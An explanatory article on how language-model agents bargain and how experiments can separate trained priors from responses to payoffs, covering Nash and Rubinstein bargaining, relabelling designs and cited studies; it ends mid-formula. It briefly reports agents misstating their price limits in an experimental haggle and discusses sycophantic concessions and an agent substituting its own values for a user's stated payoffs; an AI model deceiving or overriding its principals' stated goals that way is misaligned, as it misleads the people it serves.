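# How language-model agents bargain, and how to tell trained priors from responses to payoffs

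## Bargaining games and the language models that play them

A bargaining game is a task in which two parties can both gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement to make. Examples include a buyer and a seller haggling over a price, or two heirs dividing an estate. Economists have long used such games to study how people divide a gain. More recently, researchers have had large language models play them, using the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this setting, an agent is a language model that makes and answers offers in a bargaining task, with or without free-text messages. Its payoff is the number the task assigns to it for an outcome.

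An agent that gets a good payoff by meeting its opponent halfway may have worked out that this is the best it can get, or it may have learned in training that reasonable people meet halfway. The agent behaves the same way in both cases until the payoffs change.

### One negotiation, from prompt to deal

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 haggle over a loaf of white sandwich bread. Each copy's prompt stated its role, described the item, sketched a persona and gave a private price, $2.64 for the buyer and $1.32 for the seller. The agent could always trade on the open market at that price if the talks failed. Neither agent knew the other's price, only the range from which the experimenters had drawn it.

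In each of up to six rounds, both agents wrote a short private note on strategy and then sent a message and an offer at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, the deal closed at the midpoint of the two. The buyer opened at $1.50 and the seller at $3.20. Both private notes mentioned anchoring, which is using an early offer or number to pull the final deal towards it. In the second round the buyer rose to $1.75 and the seller came down to $2.85, complaining that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", although the seller's true limit was $1.32. In the fourth round the seller claimed that it could not go below $2.30, and the deal closed at that price.

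| Term | Meaning | In the bread deal |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation price | the worst price a party can accept without losing by the deal | $1.32 (seller), $2.64 (buyer) |
| Bargaining range, or zone of possible agreement | the prices between the two reservation prices | $1.32 to $2.64 |
| Disagreement payoff | what a party receives if there is no deal | zero gain for each |
| Surplus | the total gain a deal creates over no deal | $2.64 − $1.32 = $1.32 |
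| Share of surplus | one party's gain divided by the surplus | seller $0.98, or 74%; buyer $0.34, or 26% |
| Efficiency | the total gain achieved, divided by the largest possible total | 100% |

When price is the only issue, any price between the two sides' limits realises the whole surplus, and a breakdown wastes all of it. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, reproduce a breakdown between two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, where the seller's limit was $1,000 and the buyer's was $1,100. The seller turned down $1,000 and then $1,050, which would have left it $50 better off, and asked for $1,200. The buyer walked away. In another exchange, the buyer accepted a price above its own limit. Both failures were uncommon, and the agents closed about 92% of the negotiations in which a deal could benefit both sides.

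Scoring also requires a rule for what counts as an offer. A seller who writes that similar bicycles go for $200 has mentioned a price without proposing one. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave its agents separate commands for binding offers and for messages. The study ran 15,000 negotiations among five models released in 2025. A third of the negotiations had no bargaining range, so the right outcome was no deal. In the rest, the share that ended in a deal ranged from 86% to 98%, depending on which model was the buyer. The buyer's share of the surplus varied far more, from 12% when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from OpenAI's o3 to 62% when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3.

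As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other four models opened at roughly twice theirs. The prompt recommended aggressive opening offers, so the models could have opened high because they were following instructions. But all five had the same instructions and bargained over the same goods, so the gap between o3 and the rest came from differences between the models. The experiment doesn't show whether those differences were in habit or skill.

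A deal that covers several issues can be more or less efficient. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) gives an example with two issues, A and B, of 100 units each. One agent values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the other agent has the opposite values. If each takes all of the issue it values more, they earn 400 together. If they halve both issues, they earn 300, an efficiency of 75%. Trading across issues, or logrolling, means giving way on a less valued issue in return for a more valued one. In trials with two of Meta's Llama models, where offers had no set format, completed deals averaged 75% and 76% efficiency. These averages are close to what halving would yield, but they are weak evidence that the agents halved the issues, because there were only 30 trials per model and two of the agreements that the researchers read by hand divided the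 units nearer 60 to 40.

### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) worked out which deal two idealised parties should agree on if they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's tastes. He described each possible deal by two numbers, which measure how much each party gains compared with not cooperating. He then required that no available deal be better for both parties than the chosen one, that a symmetrical problem have a symmetrical answer, and that removing deals the parties would not have chosen not change the choice. Only one rule meets these conditions whatever scale is used to measure each party's gains, and it selects the deal that maximises the product of the two gains.

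Suppose that two parties divide 100 units, and that if they fail to agree the first receives 40 and the second nothing. If the first takes x, the product of the gains is

(x − 40) × (100 − x).

This expression is zero at x = 40 and x = 100 and peaks halfway between them, at x = 70, so Nash's solution gives the first party 70 and the second 30. Each party gains 30 over no deal, and the product of the gains is 900. An agent with a habit of equal splitting would settle on 50 and 50, where the gains are 10 and 50 and the product is only 500. The first party would get 40 without a deal, so the surplus is 60, and Nash's solution splits that surplus equally instead of splitting the full 100, as the habit does.

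In many experiments the two answers are the same. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues told both agents both reservation prices, all five of their models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, settled on average at the midpoint between those prices or below it by at most 7% of the surplus. The midpoint is Nash's solution there, but an agent could also reach it by simply averaging the two prices in its prompt, so the result favors neither explanation. Only unequal disagreement payoffs, in a game where the parties divide a fixed total, make the predictions differ.

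Names play no part in Nash's bargaining theory. In his own example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife, and Nash notes that the values he assigned to these goods are arbitrary. If the pen were a violin with the same value to each man, the solution would be the same. A label is any word for a good, an issue, an action, a role or a setting that can be changed without changing the payoffs. A language model reads the labels along with the numbers, and it has already encountered words like "pen" and "violin" in training.

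People do not follow the theory closely either. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) varied the disagreement payoffs of laboratory subjects who knew all the numbers. Agreements moved only about half as far as theory predicts. A response of that size would leave the first party with about 60 in the 100-unit game. In the researchers' analysis, risk aversion cannot explain so weak a response, but a simple model of people who care about the other party's payoff can. An agent that takes 60 may therefore be responding weakly to its payoffs or reproducing a human pattern from its training text.

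### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the haggling that Nash left out. Two players divide a pie of size 1. The first proposes a division, and the second either accepts or refuses and makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. The players have a reason to agree early because delay reduces the value of any share to them. In the best-known version, each player has a discount factor, the value today of one unit received a round later. A player with a factor of 0.9 loses a tenth of the value with every round of waiting.

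A proposer need only offer what the other player could get by refusing and waiting. Write x for the first player's share when the first player proposes, y for the second player's share when the second proposes, and d1 and d2 for their discount factors. Then

1 − x = d2·y and 1 − y = d1·x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the first mover's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

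With d1 = 0.9 and d2 = 0.8, the first player's share is 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71, and the second player accepts the remaining 0.29 at once. The first player's advantage comes partly from being more patient and partly from moving first, since the first player would still get 0.53 if both had a discount factor of 0.9. As this shared factor approaches 1, each player's share approaches one half, which is also Nash's solution when disagreement payoffs are equal.

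The argument assumes that the players know each other's discount factors, reason correctly about offers nobody will make, and care only about their own shares. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports a laboratory test with unequal discount factors, in which learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. A model of short-sighted adjustment predicted fairly well whether opening proposals would move up or down from the previous agreement. It matched the size of these moves only after the experimenters added a bias towards refusing inequitable offers.

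The ultimatum game is the plainest test of that bias. A proposer offers a division of a fixed sum, and the responder either accepts it or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. There is no second round, so d2 in Rubinstein's formula is effectively zero and the first mover's share is 1. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive amount. Human responders often refuse low offers, and Albayaydh and Zhao, summarising earlier research, say that language models do too unless they are instructed to act as pure maximisers.

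Deng and colleagues applied Rubinstein's formula to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with the seller moving first and each agent knowing the other's limit. When the prompts described the agents as patient, the seller took about 63% of the surplus on average in games with a wide bargaining range. When the prompts called both agents busy and willing to settle for a slightly worse price, the seller took about 78%. Under the formula, these shares correspond to discount factors of 0.59 and 0.28, and the researchers conclude that the agents have some kind of internal discount factor.

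The change in wording moved the price in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiment gave the agents no discount factors, and so no numerical penalty for delay to respond to. "Busy" is arguably more than a label, since the sentence tells the agent what to want. Even so, the agents' behavior agreed with a payoff-based formula without any change in the stated payoffs.

### Where a bargaining habit could come from

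Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, websites and forum threads. The collection includes market scenes, advice on buying used cars and textbook chapters on negotiation. By learning to predict this text, the model could pick up bargaining patterns without being taught to bargain, such as that sellers open with high prices or that "let's split the difference" often comes just before an agreement. The model that results from this stage is called a base model.

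Later training changes the base model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. For example, Bergemann and colleagues trained small models on transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers commonly base the scores on human preferences. A model trained after pretraining to follow instructions and human preferences is called an aligned model. If the people who judge its answers favour agreeable ones, the model may learn to agree, including with a buyer who says the price is too high.

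Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that this learned agreeableness, which researchers call sycophancy, may cause early concessions. Bergemann and colleagues point to an earlier stage of training, writing that pretraining itself rewards fluency and agreeableness. Neither team tested its explanation. The second is harder to believe as stated, because a model must produce quarrelsome text to predict a quarrel well, but only a comparison of base and aligned models can settle the question.

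Training can also leave a hard habit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, as a buyer, with its share of the surplus as the reward. After training, the average price fell by about 45% of the surplus in the condition used for training, even though the untrained seller, goods, reservation prices, payoffs and labels were all the same as before. A trained prior is a tendency of this kind, soft or hard, that a model brings from any stage of its training and that does not come from the payoffs it is given.

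An experimenter can test whether an agent responds to payoffs by changing them while keeping the wording fixed. In the 100-unit game, raising the first party's disagreement payoff from 0 to 40 moves that party's share in Nash's solution from 50 to 70, while an agent that always splits equally stays at 50. Any change in the agent's behaviour is a payoff effect. If the experimenter instead keeps the payoffs and renames the goods or the roles, any change is a label effect. Crossing the two changes in one experiment measures both effects. An agent that moves to 70 may still be using a rule of thumb from its training text, such as "halve the gain", but this counts as a response to payoffs because the deal changes with them.

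## How a test separates trained priors from responses to payoffs

An agent that follows its payoffs should behave the same way when only the labels change, and should shift its behaviour in the direction the new payoffs favour when only the payoffs change.

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give an exact definition of relabelling for games in which two players each choose an action. Every action in the original version must have exactly one counterpart in the reworded version, and matching pairs of actions must pay the same. If ℓ1 and ℓ2 translate the two players' old action names into new ones, then for each player and every pair of actions a1 and a2

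u_new(ℓ1(a1), ℓ2(a2)) = u_old(a1, a2).

Neither renaming "salary" as "issue A" nor adding that the buyer is desperate to close changes any payoff, but the added sentence gives the seller information about which offers the buyer will accept. A clean relabelling therefore has to keep both the payoffs and the agent's information fixed.

An agent that always splits equally fully meets the first requirement, because it offers half of anything, whether salary or issue A. It fails the second requirement, as the 100-unit game showed, and it also keeps offering half when one issue becomes worth more than another.

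Stability under relabelling is, on its own, poor evidence that a model is responding to payoffs. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues took cooperation rates from the charts of an earlier study, in which three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, played four games framed either as a business meeting or as a talk between friends. GPT-3.5's choices changed least between the two framings, partly because they depended little on the game. In the business version of one game, where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, GPT-3.5 cooperated in only 19% of trials, while GPT-4 cooperated in all of them.

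### Salary and office plants

Job negotiations are a common test for agents. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a hiring manager and a job candidate bargain over issues such as salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date, and each has a private table of points for these issues. If salary carries the most points, an agent that pushes for a better salary may be following the table, or it may have learned from its training text that candidates do this.

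A fictional example shows how to separate trained priors from responses to payoffs. An agent represents a job candidate and negotiates two issues, salary and office plants. In version 1, the best possible outcome for the candidate is worth 70 points on salary and 30 on plants. In version 2, the experimenter swaps these weights. The employer is a fixed program that reads only the points and always has the opposite weights to the candidate. In a coded control, the experimenter calls the issues A and B and makes each letter the 70-point issue in half of the runs. The table gives the average share of each issue that the agent keeps.

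| Version | Issue worth 70 | Share kept | Issue worth 30 | Share kept | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | salary | 0.80 | office plants | 0.30 | 65 |
| 2 | office plants | 0.45 | salary | 0.65 | 51 |
| Coded | A or B | 0.70 | B or A | 0.40 | 61 |

The agent's score is the sum of its shares, each multiplied by its weight. It earns 0.80 × 70 + 0.30 × 30 = 65 in version 1 and 0.65 × 30 + 0.45 × 70 = 51 in version 2.

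The payoff effect compares the heavy issue with the light one, averaged over the two named versions:

(0.80 + 0.45)/2 − (0.30 + 0.65)/2 = 0.625 − 0.475 = 0.15.

The label effect compares salary with plants, again averaged over both:

(0.80 + 0.65)/2 − (0.30 + 0.45)/2 = 0.725 − 0.375 = 0.35.

So the word "salary" affects what the agent keeps more than twice as much as the points do. In version 1, both effects favor the same issue, and together they produce the 0.50 gap between the agent's shares of the two issues. In version 2, they favor different issues, and the agent's share of the issue worth less to it is 0.20 higher than its share of the other.

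Version 1 alone can't distinguish between three explanations for an agent's score of 65, when halving both issues would earn 50. An experimenter who ran only that version would probably conclude that the agent was trading skilfully across issues. But the agent could be ignoring the words and always keeping 0.80 of the heavy issue and 0.30 of the light one, which would also score 65 in version 2. Or it could be ignoring the points and always keeping 0.80 of salary and 0.30 of plants, which would score 45 in version 2.

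The label effect also lowers the employer's payoff. In version 1 the employer earns 55, and the combined total is 120 out of a possible 140. In version 2 it earns 41, and the combined total is 92, less than the 100 the parties would get by splitting both issues evenly.

The coded control helps to explain why the payoff effect is so small. The effect is 0.15 when the issues have names and 0.30 when they have codes, so the agent can use the points more than it does with names, and poor reading of the point tables can't fully explain the lower figure. The names both pull the agent towards salary and weaken its response to the weights. If the effect had been 0.15 with codes too, the names would only have added a pull towards salary. Even 0.30 is far below 1.00, the effect if each side took all of its heavy issue and earned 70. The control doesn't explain that remaining gap, which could come from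 a habit of sharing or from the way the employer program makes concessions.

The fixed employer matters because the label effect could be hidden in the final deal if two copies of the same model bargained with each other. If both were drawn to salary, they would both demand most of it and might settle near half. The deal would then look like an equal split, and only the opening offers would show the label effect.

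### What to change, and what each change isolates

Exchanging the weights is one of several changes an experimenter can make, and each picks up a different kind of habit.

| Change | What stays fixed | What a shift in behaviour points to |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the names between issues | payoffs, and the set of words in the prompt | associations of the particular names |
| Replace the names with codes | payoffs and rules | the names' influence, mixed with whatever the codes suggest |
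| Replace the names with nonsense words | payoffs and rules | the names' influence, with fewer associations from letters and numbers |
| Exchange the role words, such as "buyer" and "seller" | each side's payoffs, information and turn to move | habits tied to the role |
| Shuffle the order of options | payoffs and names | a preference for a place in the list |
| Change the payoffs | every word | a response to payoffs |
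| Allow numerical offers but no messages | payoffs and names | habits that work through conversation |

Swapping names is the cleanest way to measure a label effect, because both versions have the same words and structure. With more than two issues, an experimenter can draw the weights at random. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) does this in a negotiation used to train agents. It keeps five named issues, including Environment and Employment, and randomly divides 100 points among the five for each party. Over many draws, an issue's name does not predict its value.

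The same task shows why option order needs its own check. Both parties always value the first option most on each of the five issues, so choosing it every time gives each party its best possible score. If the prompt lists the options in that order, an agent that habitually picks the first item would look like an excellent negotiator, and training on the task could teach an agent that habit.

Models can also prefer one code to another. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had open models including Llama 3.1 70B play games with two actions, A and B, and randomly drawn payoffs. The models often chose the best reply to what they had inferred about their opponent with a probability above 0.9 when that reply was A, but with a much lower probability when it was B. When the researchers swapped the letters, the models still favored the option labeled A,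 rather than the one listed first.

A bias toward one label can look like a social preference. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the options are always A and B, and A is the cooperative action in all four games, so an agent biased toward the letter A would look cooperative. The paper acknowledges that it did not rerun its main experiment with the letters swapped, and calls this an unresolved question. An easy fix is to assign each letter to each option equally often, so that the bias cancels out on average. Familiar names for actions cause a similar problem. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) recoded the options in rock-paper-scissors because models tend to favour the conventional names and the number 1.

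Nonsense words avoid some of these associations. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a learning game with no bargaining. In the original version, a player chooses one of six potions and tries to find the right sequence of ingredients for it. The nonsense version replaces "potion" with "dax", "ingredient" with "blicket", and the basic ingredients with "lif", "toma", "modi" and "koba", but keeps the rest of the instructions in plain English. A third version turns the potions into acrobatic moves named after fictional athletes. The correct sequences have the same structure in all three versions. Five models each played every version 50 times, and the table gives the average share of learning trials in which each model found the right sequence.

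| Model | Potions | Acrobatic moves | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 59% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 80% | 72% |
| Centaur | 26% | 31% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 45% | 17% |

The researchers conclude that the wording made little difference, with one exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better with acrobatic moves than with potions, because it tested possible sequences more systematically. If the researchers had compared potions only with nonsense words, they would have missed most of this effect. Comparing one set of meaningful words with nonsense words is therefore a weak test of whether wording matters, and adding a second meaningful set is worth the extra runs.

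Renaming also did not change one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's habits. In all 50 runs of the potion version, its favourite potion was the one listed first, and the same was true of its favourite "dax". The game had ten arrangements, with different potions in each place, which showed that the preference was for position. If a bargaining experiment renamed its issues but always listed the most heavily weighted one first, researchers would mistake such a habit for a response to payoffs.

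Roles are harder to change without changing something else. Swapping the words "buyer" and "seller" is a relabelling only if each party keeps its payoffs, information and place in the order of moves. Adding detail to a role, such as the word "busy" in the Gemini prompts, tends to imply what the agent should value.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested the effect of roles in a policy game among an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. They varied whether each agent received a persona describing its motives and whether it saw the payoff table. The payoffs supported all four agents going green in some scenarios and none going green in others. They measured how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing its choice alone.

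With personas, Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium 96% of the time in the green scenarios. This resembles version 1 of the salary example, since an activist's persona and the payoffs both favoured going green. In the other scenarios, agents with personas almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. When the researchers removed the personas and showed the payoffs, two Qwen models reached the polluting equilibrium 65% to 90% of the time, but Qwen-32B's success in the green scenarios fell from 96% to 17%. An agent that followed its payoffs would have done well in both kinds of scenario. Removing the personas may have replaced a habit of going green with a habit of acting selfishly, or these small models may have struggled with a table of sixteen outcomes with four payoffs each. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the story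 changed along with the payoffs, and action names such as "POLLUTE" stayed in every condition.

Some changes to payoffs should have no effect on behaviour. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff by the same number in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more in any one round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. This leaves the strategic problem unchanged. Similarly, multiplying all the amounts in the 100-unit game by ten leaves the split in Nash's bargaining solution at 70 to 30. An agent that demands a larger proportion when the numbers are larger has changed its behaviour, although the theory gives no reason for the change. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) warns that a cooperation rate from a single set of payoffs may be an artefact of that scale and wording. A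 good experiment therefore includes one payoff change that should change the deal and another that should not.

Removing the messages from a negotiation tests whether a habit depends on conversation. If an agent gives up salary too easily when the employer can write to it, but holds firm when both sides exchange only numbers, it is probably giving way to arguments or complaints. If another agent favours salary just as strongly without messages as with them, conversation isn't the cause of that preference.

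### Understanding, repetition and the statistical model

An agent can ignore its payoffs because it has misread them or wasn't paying attention, and its choices can then look like a preference. People often misread payoffs in experiments. Freeman, Petersen and Tong (2022) gave participants a decision in which it was easy to identify a failure to maximise money, and found that many failed under fairly standard instructions. Better ways of reinforcing the instructions eliminated half of these choices.

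Researchers can check a language model's comprehension by asking it which issue is worth more to it and how many points a given deal would earn. Asking a separate copy of the agent is safer, because answering these questions during the negotiation might draw the agent's attention to the points. Sobotka and colleagues found that adding a model's own inferences about its opponent to its prompt changed its choices considerably but didn't reliably improve them.

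An agent that answers correctly may still not use what it knows. In the same study, models earned less than they would have by choosing the best reply to their own stated estimates of the opponent's behaviour. An agent that passes the check and still keeps too much salary is failing to turn payoffs into offers. If it fails the check, the experiment can't distinguish a strong habit from a misread table.

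The test needs repeated runs because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In the salary example, the agent keeps 0.50 more of salary than of plants in version 1 and 0.20 more in version 2. The payoff effect is half the difference between these gaps, or 0.15.

 

If the salary-minus-plants gap varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error of the payoff effect is 0.30/√(2n), where n is the number of runs per version. With five runs per version, the standard error is about 0.095, so an effect of 0.15 could easily be noise. With fifty, it is 0.03, and the same effect is five standard errors from zero.

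Running the same prompt more times doesn't show whether the result holds for other wordings. A thousand negotiations over salary and office plants would measure the effect of those two names precisely, but wouldn't show whether "signing bonus" and "parking space" have a similar effect. An experimenter who wants to generalise needs several pairs of names and should treat the pairs as a sample. The unit of analysis should be the whole negotiation, since the offers within one negotiation depend on each other.

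A regression can then estimate both effects together. Let "heavy" equal 1 for the issue worth 70 and 0 for the other, and let "salary" equal 1 for salary and 0 for plants:

share kept = b0 + b1·heavy + b2·salary + b3·(heavy × salary).

In the example, b0 is 0.30, the share of plants the agent keeps when they are worth little. The payoff coefficient b1 is 0.15 and the label coefficient b2 is 0.35, matching the effects worked out above. The interaction b3 is zero because extra weight raises the share by 0.15 for both salary and plants. If b3 were not zero, the agent would respond more to points on one issue than on the other, and the average payoff effect would be b1 + b3/2. Adding the coded runs to the model introduces another interaction, between weight and the presence of names. It is −0.15 here because the names reduce the payoff effect by 0.15.

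Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does "clean" really mean?*, used a crossed design of this kind, pairing each of four wordings with each of two payoff tables. Their 809 participants each played a single prisoner's dilemma online. Cooperating gave the partner 2.5 times what it cost the player in one table and 1.25 times in the other. Describing the game as price competition in a market roughly halved the odds of cooperation compared with neutral wording. The less favourable payoffs cut the odds by about two-thirds. Both effects came from the same regression, so the researchers could compare them directly.

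The effect of wording also appeared to depend on how much cooperation cost. Wording about joint protection against losses made no detectable difference when the cost was low, but it reduced cooperation when the cost was high. The effect of the competition wording remained after the researchers excluded the roughly 39% of participants who failed at least one comprehension question, so confusion does not explain it.

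Interactions between story and payoffs can be much larger in language models. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues collected cooperation rates for GPT-4 in games set in different social situations. In a business meeting, it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperated in a game where cooperation gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. Among friends, it cooperated at least 99% of the time in both games, to the nearest percentage point. Averaging the label effect across games would hide the fact that payoffs governed GPT-4's choice in the business meeting but made almost no difference among friends.

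### Objections to relabelling

Codes may also suggest a setting. "Issue A" beside a table of points looks like a game theory exercise, and models are trained on many such exercises and their answers. Engel and Rand's participants cooperated about as often under neutral wording as when the instructions put them on a team with the other player, and Engel and Rand conclude that people imagine a cooperative setting when the instructions give none. Language models may assume a different setting, since some experiments with one-shot games suggest that abstract wording makes their play more self-interested.

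This is a good reason not to assume that the coded version shows the agent's true preferences. But the main estimate doesn't need a neutral version. It compares salary with plants after each has been given each weight, and both names are ordinary words in the same job negotiation. The codes are only an additional condition, and an experimenter can check them by using several sets of codes.

Telling the agent how the experiment assigned the weights may also help. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) found that a prompt is ambiguous when it omits the experimental design, and that explaining the randomisation reduces the ambiguity. In the salary example, a weight of 70 on office plants might suggest an eccentric candidate or a typing error. Saying that the experimenter drew the weights at random removes that inference. If the agent still favours salary, the case for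 a trained prior is stronger.

Another objection is that removing familiar words makes a task harder, so an agent may respond less to payoffs simply because it has lost track of them. Planning tests partly support this. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a test that replaces names such as "stack" with symbols such as "act3" without explaining them to the model. In a similar test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with their ordinary names and none after the researchers replaced the names with random strings.

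The same concern applies to experiments with people. The economist Vernon Smith advised experimenters to "let the explicit reward structure be the singular source of valuation", and abstract instructions became standard in experimental economics. Alekseev, Charness and Gneezy (2017), in *Experimental methods*, reply that meaningful context, such as "employer and worker" instead of "player 1 and player 2", can improve understanding and reduce confusion. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, question whether adding detail always reduces control, and note that there is little systematic evidence.

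Swapping names largely avoids the difficulty because it removes no words. Codes can make the task harder, but that should weaken the response to payoffs, so it can't explain why the agent in the example responds twice as strongly with codes as with names. If the response had been weaker with codes, the experimenter would need the comprehension check to interpret it. The added difficulty also depends on how much is renamed. A planning problem can require a model to track many renamed actions and conditions over a long sequence, while a negotiation over two issues has two new names. Molinaro and colleagues replaced only the key words of their game and kept the rules in English, and no model's average accuracy fell by more than about six percentage points.

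The last objection is that users often want an agent to use context. Someone who asks an agent to negotiate a job offer may never mention salary, but would still be unhappy if the agent traded it away for a minor perk. When the user's instructions are incomplete, the word "salary" is evidence about what the user wants, and a good agent should use that evidence. In that case, replacing the word with a code removes information, so the change is no longer a pure relabelling.

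The test applies when the stated payoffs are complete. If a candidate has told the agent that plants are worth 70 and salary 30, and that nothing else counts, an agent that favors salary earns 51 points, less than it could have earned by following the stated payoffs. It may be reasonable for the agent to ask whether the numbers are right, but it should not replace them with its own without saying so. An experimenter can test for this by running the negotiation once with complete payoffs and once with the payoffs left out. A useful agent would rely on the issue names only when the payoffs are left out.

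## One-shot games retold with different stories

In a one-shot game, each player makes a single choice, with no haggling and no chance to learn about the other player. A researcher can therefore run thousands of games and change one thing at a time, which makes it easy to test each label with each set of payoffs.

### Four games and five settings

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, ran the experiment behind the business-meeting and friendship figures quoted earlier. Their models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date, but the design is still worth studying. Two players each choose an action called C or D, the usual initials for cooperating and defecting. These are the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, with the player's own points first:

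| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses C | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| Player chooses D | 10, 2 | 3, 3 |

If the other player chooses C, choosing D earns 10 points and choosing C earns 5. If the other player chooses D, choosing D earns 3 and choosing C earns 2. D is therefore the dominant action, because it earns more whatever the other player does. A player who wants only points should choose it under any story.

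The other three games use the same four numbers. Swapping the 5s and 10s gives the Stag Hunt, where each player does best by matching the other. Swapping the 2s and 3s gives Snowdrift, also called Chicken, where each player does best by doing the opposite. Making both swaps gives the Prisoner's Delight, where C is dominant.

Lorè and Heydari set each game in five situations: a summit between two states, a meeting of two chief executives, talks on environmental policy, a conversation between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of game and situation 300 times. To compare how much the game and the situation affected cooperation, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted cooperation from both. They then removed predictors in every possible combination and recorded how much worse the predictions became.

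For GPT-3.5, the five settings were the five most important of the nine predictors. For GPT-4, the games mattered more than the settings on average, although the friendship setting ranked second. For Llama 2, friendship ranked first, but the games again mattered slightly more on average. GPT-3.5's ranking means less than it appears to, because neither the story nor the payoffs had much effect on GPT-3.5. None of its predictors scored above 0.016, while GPT-4's highest score was 0.186.

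The cooperation rates show this more directly. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the figures below off the published charts for two of the five settings.

| Game | GPT-3.5: business, friends | GPT-4: business, friends | Llama 2: business, friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9%, 32% | 0%, 99% | 3%, 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13%, 34% | 0%, 99% | 14%, 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17%, 34% | 82%, 100% | 57%, 100% |
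| Prisoner's Delight | 19%, 43% | 100%, 100% | 86%, 100% |

The games differ only by the two swaps, so the table shows how much the payoffs affected cooperation in each story. In the business meeting, swapping the 5s and 10s raised cooperation by an average of 91 percentage points for GPT-4, 63 for Llama 2 and 7 for GPT-3.5. Among friends, the same swap raised it by 1 point for GPT-4, 8 for Llama 2 and 5 for GPT-3.5.

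Lorè and Heydari fault GPT-4 for sorting the four games into two groups, and credit Llama 2 with a finer understanding because its cooperation rates differed from game to game. The payoffs don't support this criticism. If a player thinks the other will cooperate with a probability above one in six, defecting is the better choice in Snowdrift and cooperating is the better choice in the Stag Hunt. A player who expects this and wants only points should therefore defect in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift and cooperate in the other two games, which is nearly what GPT-4 did in the business meeting. Llama 2's mixed choices could come from a subtler reading of the games or from noise.

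The friendship story is harder to interpret because it changed the stated goal. In the business prompt, the goal was "the largest profit to your firm", while in the friendship prompt it was whatever would most benefit the friendship and suit the player's values. The friendship prompt also described the friend as having similar motives. Both prompts measured success in points, and the instructions for each game set the highest possible score as the aim in every setting, but a model still had some reason to act differently among friends.

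A stronger expectation that a friend will cooperate can't explain the change in behaviour. In Snowdrift, that expectation is a reason to defect, yet GPT-4's cooperation rose from 0% to 99%. A wish to maximise the pair's total points can't explain it either, because if the friend is sure to choose C, the pair earns 13 points when GPT-4 chooses D and only 10 when it chooses C. The remaining explanations are the stated goal of preserving the friendship and a trained prior that friends cooperate and share equally, and the design can't distinguish between them.

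Some of the odd choices may have come from poor arithmetic. The prompts asked for a single letter, but in a few separate runs the researchers also asked for reasons. GPT-3.5 justified defecting in the Prisoner's Delight by treating 2 points as more than 3. Lorè and Heydari suggest that GPT-3.5's defections might reflect spite, but errors like this could explain them without it. GPT-4 mistook a Stag Hunt for a prisoner's dilemma, though it still chose to cooperate.

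### A robustness score from published charts

In July 2026, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues used the two settings in the table to compute a score for strategic robustness. They recalculated the published rates and ran no new models, so the score describes models from 2023.

The score compares how often a model chose each action under two stories. If p and q are the two sets of frequencies and m is their average, then

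R = 1 − D(p, q) / ln 2, where D(p, q) = ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m).

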